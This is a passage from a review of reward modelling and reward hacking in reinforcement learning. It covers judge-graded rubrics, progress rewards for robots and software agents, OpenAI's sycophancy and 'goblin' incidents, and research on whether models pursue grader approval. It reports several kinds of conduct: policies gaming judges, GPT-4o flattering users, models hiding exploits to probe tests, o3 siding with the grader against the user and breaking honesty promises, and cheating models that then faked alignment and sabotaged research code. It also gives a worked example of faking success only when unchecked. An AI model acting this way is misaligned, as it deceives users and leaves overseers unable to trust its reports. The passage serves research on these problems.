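The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among existing answers, but it hardly improved the policy. One that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by about 6 points. The policy was a Tulu model, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked much better when they came from the same line of models as the policy, though the experiments do not show why. Reward models fitted to different prompts from those used in training also did worse. A very low benchmark score was a useful warning of poor training results, but a high score did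 not guarantee good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but only as it was at the time of measurement.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked how a policy's answers changed during training. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it considered satisfied. An answer can earn points this way for qualities such as clear language or good organisation, even if it fails to help the user.

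In one study, researchers trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded answers to separate test questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on the medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

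The stronger judge is itself an imperfect measure of the true reward. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score rose while the other fell, but a judge's errors might change as the answers do. The answers also suggest that quality declined. Late in training, many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. The training judge's errors were also almost all in the policy's favour. It accepted many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but rejected at most 3.1% that the stronger judge accepted. A benchmark built before training would contain few answers like these, so a judge could do well on it and still reward them.

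To make it harder for the policy to gain from one easy criterion, Yang and colleagues propose ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being ignored, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first loses its entire lead half of the time and the second only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

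Removing half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. The gains were largest on criteria that required substance, such as comparing findings or explaining limitations. Removing groups of similar criteria together helped further, because a near-copy left in place could keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the score with no intervention.

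The evidence comes from one run per setting. The smallest model gained nothing on the medical test with half the criteria removed. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on the science test still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

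## Reward models that score the progress of robots and software agents

An agent that carries out a long task usually gets no partial credit for failure, unlike an answer that a judge grades against a list of criteria. The agent earns 1 if everything is right at the end and 0 otherwise. Success becomes rare as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.9 completes the task only 0.5% of the time, and eight attempts all fail with probability 96%. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) proved in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that when each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of a success-only update shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. At $p = 0.9$, every 20 additional steps reduce this ratio by about two thirds.

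Early in training, all the attempts in a group often fail. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first round, the model made eight attempts at each task, and all eight failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

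### When all eight attempts fail

GRPO rescales rewards by the average and standard deviation of each group of attempts, so a group of eight attempts that all earn 0 provides no information about the task. If the task instead has four requirements, each of which a program can check, the reward could be the share of requirements that an attempt meets.

| Attempts | Requirements met | Success reward | Rescaled | Progress score | Rescaled |
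|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Three | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| One | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +2 |

The progress scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.25. Training on them makes the two highest-scoring failures more likely and the three lowest-scoring failures less likely, which should help if the highest-scoring failures made real progress toward success.

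The rescaling also amplifies errors, as it did with the hedged answers. If a faulty progress model gave these scores to eight equally useless attempts, the update would be just as strong.

Progress scores can't always distinguish between failures in the same group. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found distinguishable differences in progress in 54.9% of groups in which every attempt failed for a 4-billion-parameter model, and in 38.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

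### Scoring a robot's progress from video

A robot's progress is harder to check because the program checking it usually has only camera images. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of output.

| Output | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the current state | The task is 60% complete | The number may be poorly calibrated |
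| Change between two moments | The last action added 5% | Errors accumulate over a long task |
| Ranking | Attempt A got further than B | It has to be converted into a reward |
| Program | Minus the distance from cup to shelf | It needs measurements that real robots often lack |

Rewarding an agent for its current progress score can lead to very different behaviour from rewarding it for the change in that score. A robot that hovers for ten steps at 90% completion earns 9 points under the first reward and nothing under the second. The first reward has the same fault as the one that kept an agent at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

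Training data for these models often come from successful demonstrations, with later frames labelled as closer to completion. This labelling takes little effort, but real progress is uneven, and a model can learn to track elapsed time instead of progress on the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests on smooth, successful demonstrations can't reveal this mistake. The current image may also leave the stage of the task ambiguous. For example, a robot that has to put away several objects looks nearly the same when it picks up the first as when it picks up the second.

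Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, added failures to the training data. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and trained it on more than a million videos and other recordings covering 21 kinds of robot as well as people. For each video, the model estimates progress and success. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the better attempt. In successful demonstrations the target for progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, but most failures have no such target because nobody has graded them. They enter the training through comparisons, of which there are three kinds:

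- A success beats a failure at the same task. Where people have graded partial success, the higher grade wins.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task, whose progress target is 0 throughout.
- A normal clip beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards, and the progress target falls during the reversed part.

Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. The comparisons seldom rank one ungraded failure against another, so the model must infer most differences between failures from what it learned about successes, reversals and wrong tasks.

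Training on comparisons between attempts improved the model's progress scores, even though a separate output predicts the winner of each comparison. Liang and colleagues tested the model on new scenes by correlating its final scores with the correct order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The rank correlation was 0.31 after training on progress alone, 0.54 after adding comparisons without failed attempts, and 0.64 after including the failures. The average gap between the scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest gap is small enough that some failures could score above some successes.

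### Dropped objects, stalled arms and wrong tasks

In one example, a robot has to put a marker in a pen holder. Robometer's progress score rises as the arm approaches and falls sharply when the marker drops. The score from RoboReward, an earlier model that grades progress from 1 to 5, stays high after the drop. When an arm keeps moving without getting anywhere, Robometer's score levels off or fluctuates without reaching success. To test whether the models can detect when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong instruction, Liang and colleagues took a set of successful videos and scored each one against every instruction in the set. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the other models did.

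They also used the scores to detect failures in 100 attempts by a robot arm at seven tasks. Seventy attempts had failed, half through irreversible events such as drops and spills and half through too little progress. Robometer's average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81. RoboReward scored 0.74, and GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 0.33. Robometer's lowest score on any task was 0.58, for towel folding. With only about 14 attempts per task, small differences between models on a single task could be due to chance.

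Liang and colleagues then used the scores to train a robot that had already learned from other data. On a one-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but was still 20% with RoboReward. Each rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

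Robometer can miss events that fall between its eight frames and kinds of failure that are rare in its training data. It receives no touch data, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips. On a separate collection of robot failures, it scored successes only 0.14 above failures on average, and fine-tuning on that collection raised the gap to 0.30. The successful training runs don't prove that the scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that such results also depend on how the robot explores, how its policy works and how people reset the scene between attempts.

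### Three ways to measure a software agent's progress

Software agents leave behind files, settings and database entries that a program can inspect. ProCredit, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses the tests that decide whether a task has succeeded. It reruns them after every turn, meaning each time the agent acts and receives a response. Progress $\Phi_t$ is the share of tests that pass after turn $t$, leaving out tests that already passed at the start. With $R$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $T$ turns in the attempt, the total score is

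$$S = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0), \qquad c = 0.5.$$

In one example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, labelled Gym and Work. In one attempt, the agent only reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete, which scores 0. In another, it moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but leaves Work on, which scores 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33. A complete attempt scores 1.5.

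ProCredit also assigns credit within an attempt. Each turn gets the reward from that turn onwards, minus the group's average. A turn that makes a test pass therefore gets more credit than the turn after it. In the attempt that forgets the Work alarm, the last turn, where the agent declares the task complete, gets the least credit.

A maths solution has no such state to inspect. Progressive point matching, the method of Fu and colleagues, starts from a reference solution and lists its intermediate results, called reasoning points. After each segment of an attempt, a language model judges which points have been reached, and the reward for the segment is the number of new ones. Counting points this way could favour unfinished work. Suppose the reference has ten points, ending with the answer. An attempt that reaches the first nine and stops would get 9, while a correct solution that takes another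 route and shares only three intermediate points would get 4. The method therefore also counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Since all points lead to the answer, a correct solution always gets 10.

The third method needs neither tests nor a reference solution. Fan and colleagues sent a log of each attempt to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and asked for each step whether it had made progress towards the task. If $p_k$ is the probability for step $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the eight attempts, the credit is

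$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}.$$

They added a multiple of this credit to the rescaled reward from GRPO. In one ALFWorld group, all eight attempts at a task with a potato failed. Jev gave high probabilities to reaching and opening the fridge and microwave and to taking the potato, and near-zero probabilities to steps that had no effect. The pattern was similar across the nine groups from the first round in which every attempt failed. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object accounted for 21% of all steps, but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

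### What the progress scores add

Ma and colleagues trained three models on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that each model completed. Figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs, while each untrained model has a single figure.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO, success only | Best success-only method | Progress added to the total only | ProCredit |
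|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.8 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 19.5 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 37.3 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

ProCredit's lead over the best success-only method is clear only for the smallest model. On a harder test that included unfamiliar applications, it completed 53.0%, 63.9% and 68.1% of tasks, 0.7 to 3.9 points more than the best success-only method.

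The method in the fifth column uses the same total score as ProCredit, so it ranks failed attempts in the same way, but it gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. It did not reliably beat GRPO. Ranking the failures is therefore not enough by itself, and most of the gain seems to come from rewarding the turn that made the progress.

Crediting separate parts of an attempt also helped on the longest tasks that Fu and colleagues tested, artificial maths problems with an adjustable number of steps. On 16-step problems, the success rate was 8.4% after training on success alone, 33.4% with point matching applied to whole attempts and 41.5% with point matching applied to segments. On 24-step problems, the rates were 9.1%, 8.9% and 19.1%. On 8-step problems, the segment version did slightly worse than training on success alone, at 65.2% against 68.4%.

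The advantage was smaller on real maths problems. Point matching solved 25.8% of its training problems, compared with 20.3% for GRPO, but the gap narrowed to 45.9% against 44.1% on separate test problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, point matching did worse than GRPO, at 53.5% against 56.0%.

Fan and colleagues report the largest gains, though only for one small model. Averaged over the runs for each method, adding their credit to GRPO raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld rooms used in training, from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. The environments measured these rates without using Jev's scores. The credit also improved the overall results of two methods that already rewarded individual steps. But with one of them, success at tasks involving two objects fell from 81.1% to 67.8% in the training rooms, though results varied widely between runs.

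### When unfinished work earns more

Any reward that scores some failures higher than others can also lead an agent to aim for a failure. Potential-based shaping avoids this by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, but then all failures from the same start receive the same total, as they do under the success reward. Ma et al. and Fu et al. therefore keep the final progress in the score. Both prove that if some policy can complete the task with certainty, the best policies are the same as under the success reward. Only success earns the maximum score, so no policy can score higher than one that always succeeds.

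If no policy is certain to succeed, the best policy can depend on which reward is used. Suppose a cautious agent always gets nine tenths of the way but never finishes, while a bold one finishes with probability $q$ and otherwise achieves nothing. Under the success reward, the bold agent scores higher whenever $q$ is above zero. Point matching gives the cautious agent 0.9 of the maximum and the bold one $q$, so the bold agent scores higher only if $q > 0.9$. ProCredit gives them 0.45 and $1.5q$, so the bold agent needs only $q > 0.3$. The extra point for success makes ProCredit much safer here. A smaller $c$ would make it safer still, but it would also weaken the differences between failures in groups that also contain a success.

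Every training task in AppWorld has a known solution and behaves predictably, so the condition holds there. But the condition concerns the best possible policy, and training can still stall at a policy that almost succeeds.

Violating the condition did no visible harm in one experiment. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of a model on very hard maths problems, one limited to 4,000 tokens per answer and the other to 8,000. The 4,000-token version never succeeded at the start of training, so all of its reward came from intermediate points. It still did better than the 8,000-token version when both were tested with 16,000 tokens. The 8,000-token version had learned to guess an answer early and stop, probably because its limit left just enough room for an occasional success.

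ProCredit rewards only changes in progress, so, as with potential-based shaping, an agent that switches an alarm off, on and off again gets no more reward than one that switches it off once. However, ProCredit's progress measure leaves out tests that passed at the start. An agent that makes every requested change but also breaks something that was already correct would fail the task with full progress and score 0.5, more than the attempt that only forgot one alarm.

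Fan and colleagues saw agents collect credit without finishing their tasks. In one control run, they replaced Jev's scores with a rule that gave 1 to any valid, non-repeated step that had an effect. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine things. After 60 rounds, it solved 11.7% of validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone and 71.1% with Jev's scores. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

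Jev's own scores caused a similar problem in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases correctly got a low average probability of 0.08. Searches averaged 0.46, and the average over all steps was 0.20. Measured against that overall average, a typical purchase got negative credit and a typical search got positive credit. In a pilot run, the agent learned to browse, and attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, so neither kind of action gains credit as a whole. With this change, purchases did not fall in the pilot. They recommend checking the average score of each kind of action before training, which would have revealed the problem.

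They also checked whether the ALFWorld agent was learning to get high scores from Jev without solving tasks. During the first 25 of 150 rounds of one run, failed attempts almost never had a higher average score than the typical success. This is weak reassurance, because the log sent to Jev included each attempt's outcome, and an agent may learn to exploit a score only later. For example, the repaired reward for insulin dosing became harmful only when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on it for much longer.

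## Deployed systems and what agents learn from a wrong reward

Fan and colleagues could tell that their agents were browsing instead of buying because WebShop records every purchase. Most chatbot conversations leave no such record of success, so developers depend partly on users and employees to notice when a reward is wrong. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such cases in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

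In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

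Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.15 points towards flattery. The candid answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points, and training makes it more common.

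In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad decision may press thumbs-up long before the decision goes wrong, so the ratings can be an accurate record of what users liked but a poor measure of what was good for them. This is more like the badly chosen measures that Pan and colleagues studied than a fitting error, although OpenAI's account doesn't rule out fitting errors too.

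The tests before release had some of the same flaws as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings was likely to do well. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

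After the withdrawal, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to giving more weight to hands-on testing, and to letting some users try new models early. These changes mostly concern testing, but OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

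### A reward for goblins

OpenAI traced the cause more precisely in a case that did much less harm. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were putting these creatures into metaphors. These metaphors became more common with GPT-5.4 and were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

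OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, but the published part doesn't mention goblins. If the answers were otherwise equally good, this is the same kind of oversensitivity as in the hedging experiment, where a reward model favoured words like "possibly".

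The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions as in Nerdy answers. Reused data probably spread the habit further. OpenAI trains new models partly by having them imitate answers that earlier models wrote, and many examples in this data for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. A model that learns from such examples uses the words more often, so more of them can get into the data for the next model. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

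Ordinary tests missed the habit because no evaluation score fell, and a single goblin in an answer can be charming. OpenAI found it while checking for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in answers asked colleagues to include them in the check.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered their names out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction about goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

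### How much a case report can show

The two accounts differ in how well they support their explanations. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without that signal and change nothing else. Tien and colleagues could do this with a small reward model for a simulated arm, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

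The evidence on the goblins is stronger. OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same task, tracked the habit through training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found the words in the data for a later model. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. The reward was supposed to favour playfulness, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the word. If playfulness explains the higher scores, the reward may have scored the style correctly, and the policy may have learned the word because it often appeared in playful answers.

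Case reports can't show how common such problems are, because developers choose which ones to publish and can't report those they haven't noticed. OpenAI explained the goblins after a Wired report drew attention to the strange instruction in Codex, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. Mentions of goblins were easy to count once someone thought to look for them. Flattery is harder to detect because it has no fixed vocabulary, and a subtler change in the quality of advice might be harder still.

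### Replacing the reward model with a check

A developer can avoid errors in a learned reward by not using one. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, a language model it trained to reason using only reinforcement learning after initial training on text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains that policies may exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models takes extra computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek instead used two simple rules. One rewarded correct results, which a program checked by comparing final mathematics answers with known ones or by running code on test cases. The other rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between specified markers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

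DeepSeek still used reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness when it trained R1, its model for general use, because no simple program can check whether advice is helpful. According to a later version of the report, DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, since longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The curves of Gao and colleagues support this precaution, which limits how far the policy can optimise an imperfect reward.

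A check can also leave out part of what the owner wants. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning because its rules covered only the result and the format. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for using a single language and accepted a slight loss of accuracy. A check of the final answer also misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and it gives no guidance on tasks where every attempt fails.

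Agents can also attack the check itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In another example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training for an odd number, but the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and ignore the user.

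### Does the agent pursue the reward?

The odd-number example suggests that a model can make its grader's approval a goal. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce this goal. This matters when the reward is wrong because an agent that only repeats what earned reward in training is limited to the reward errors it encountered there, while an agent that pursues high scores could look for new ones.

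Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way brains do, argues that agents will come to seek whatever their reward measures. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Almost all rewards in current use are behaviourist, including reward models that score answers. If an owner punishes an agent for every theft the owner discovers, an agent that never steals and one that never gets caught both go unpunished, so the reward can teach the agent only to avoid getting caught, not to prefer honesty.

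A larger punishment doesn't remove this problem. In a hypothetical case, an agent can do half of its tasks honestly and fake the other half. It earns 1 point for each completed task and each fake that nobody checks. People check one task in ten, and the agent loses 10 points for each fake they catch.

| Behaviour on the hard half of the tasks | Average reward over all tasks |
|---|---|
| Admits failure | 0.50 |
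| Always fakes success | 0.45 |
| Fakes success only when nobody will check | 0.95 |

Doubling the punishment makes constant faking much worse for an agent, but it doesn't affect one that can tell when people will check and fakes only when they won't. The argument depends on the agent having this ability and on training producing this behaviour. It is strongest for a capable agent that keeps learning and planning for a long time.

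Alex Turner gave the main argument on the other side earlier, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Turner argues that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to change the agent, and that the agent need not know the reward exists. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes Turner's example of an agent that has learned to grab trash whenever it recognises trash near the centre of its view. This rule earns reward but contains no concept of reward. If the owner delivers the reward by pressing a button and leaves the button within reach, an agent with only this rule has no reason to press it. People can likewise know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason.

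The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Turner claims only that earning reward in training doesn't automatically make reward an agent's goal, which leaves open that some agents could pursue it. Byrnes's thief doesn't have to care about the reward itself, since a habit of avoiding detection is enough. Turner and Byrnes differ most on how closely an agent's habits will match the reward after long training. A policy that pursues reward has to represent its grader in some way, and using that representation has to earn more reward than simpler habits do.

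The spinning arm in Reacher almost certainly doesn't meet these conditions, because its policy is a small network that receives only physical measurements. A large language model, by contrast, was trained on text about reinforcement learning and graders, and it can reason about how someone will score its answer.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to test whether a language model pursues its grader's approval or has learned only habits is to change its belief about what the grader prefers. The model's behaviour should change with the belief if it pursues approval, but change little if it has learned only habits. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, define reward-seeking by this kind of sensitivity.

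They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a world in which the program that grades code rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs from the first copy that used mainly double quotation marks, and $R_2$ the share from the second copy. The measure of reward-seeking is

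$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive number means the model followed the grader's preference, and a negative number means it followed the users'. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't have copied its behavior from them.

Giving two parties opposing preferences solved a problem from earlier trials, which had described only one party's preference. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain way of writing lists, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, because models can recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

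To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models.

They then applied it to o3 at several stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, whether the opposing party was users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties.

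In another experiment, the choice did matter. The model could complete a coding task only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the difference in log-odds computed from these percentages.

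| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late version of the model broke its promise nearly 87% of the time. After reading documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. Its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and its written reasoning often made this explicit.

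These results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone, since the two copies differed only in the content of the documents. The increase during training also fits Byrnes's expectation that behaviour will follow the reward more closely over time. But the results don't refute Turner's account of how reward works. Training may have strengthened computations about the grader because they led to high scores, just as it strengthened the trash-grabbing rule. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, so training would tend to strengthen it.

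The method has several weaknesses. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. In some tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but can't rule out that some other difference favoured one party. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. A version of o3 without safety training may also behave differently from the one OpenAI released.

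The effect may also be specific to certain models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently in many ways, so this result limits how far one can generalise from o3 but does not show that the original finding was wrong.

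### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Variety in training tasks could explain some differences between models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

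Shang and colleagues' growth rule, under which common behaviours with above-average rewards gain weight fastest, shows how this could happen. Suppose training divides its time equally among $N$ tasks. Each task has its own habit that succeeds, which the policy uses 20% of the time. It could also succeed in every task by working out what the grader wants, but it does this only 0.1% of the time. If both approaches always earn full reward, their weights initially grow at rates proportional to

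$$\frac{0.2}{N} \quad\text{for each habit, and}\quad 0.001 \quad\text{for reasoning about the grader}.$$

Training strengthens each habit only on its own task, but strengthens the reasoning on every task. The reasoning starts out 200 times less common than any habit, so with 10 tasks, each habit's weight grows 20 times as fast as the weight on the reasoning. With 1,000 tasks, the reasoning grows five times as fast as any habit. The two rates are equal at 200 tasks, or at 2,000 if the reasoning starts out ten times rarer. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even from a very low starting probability.

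Van der Weij and colleagues report that experiments with several training pipelines and models support their framework. This is evidence that the framework can describe how traits spread, but it doesn't mean every varied training run will produce a reward-seeker. In the calculation above, reasoning about the grader works equally well in every task, and practice in one task carries over fully to the others. A real model may reason about graders in coding tasks but hardly ever in conversation. Habits can also carry over between tasks, as the goblins did, which would reduce the advantage of a general strategy.

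### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Rewarding a failure as if it were a success can also change behaviour that the reward never measured. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning reward, for example by cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage research code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

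The faulty rewards in this study came from automatic checks on the tasks, such as tests that a program could appear to pass by ending early. The study didn't use a preference model, so it doesn't show that errors in a learned reward, like the one that favoured flattery in GPT-4o, have the same consequences. The researchers also told the model how to cheat and chose environments they knew were vulnerable, so their results don't indicate how often the problem would arise otherwise.

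Højmark and colleagues found a similar connection in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Switching which style the grader preferred changed this model's coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat had made it much more responsive to the grader's preferences, even on trivial matters such as quotation marks.

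Whether the training instructions permit cheating also affects what the model learns from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and earned reward for it, so the reward alone did not determine how it behaved elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy because models trained this way can still generalise badly.
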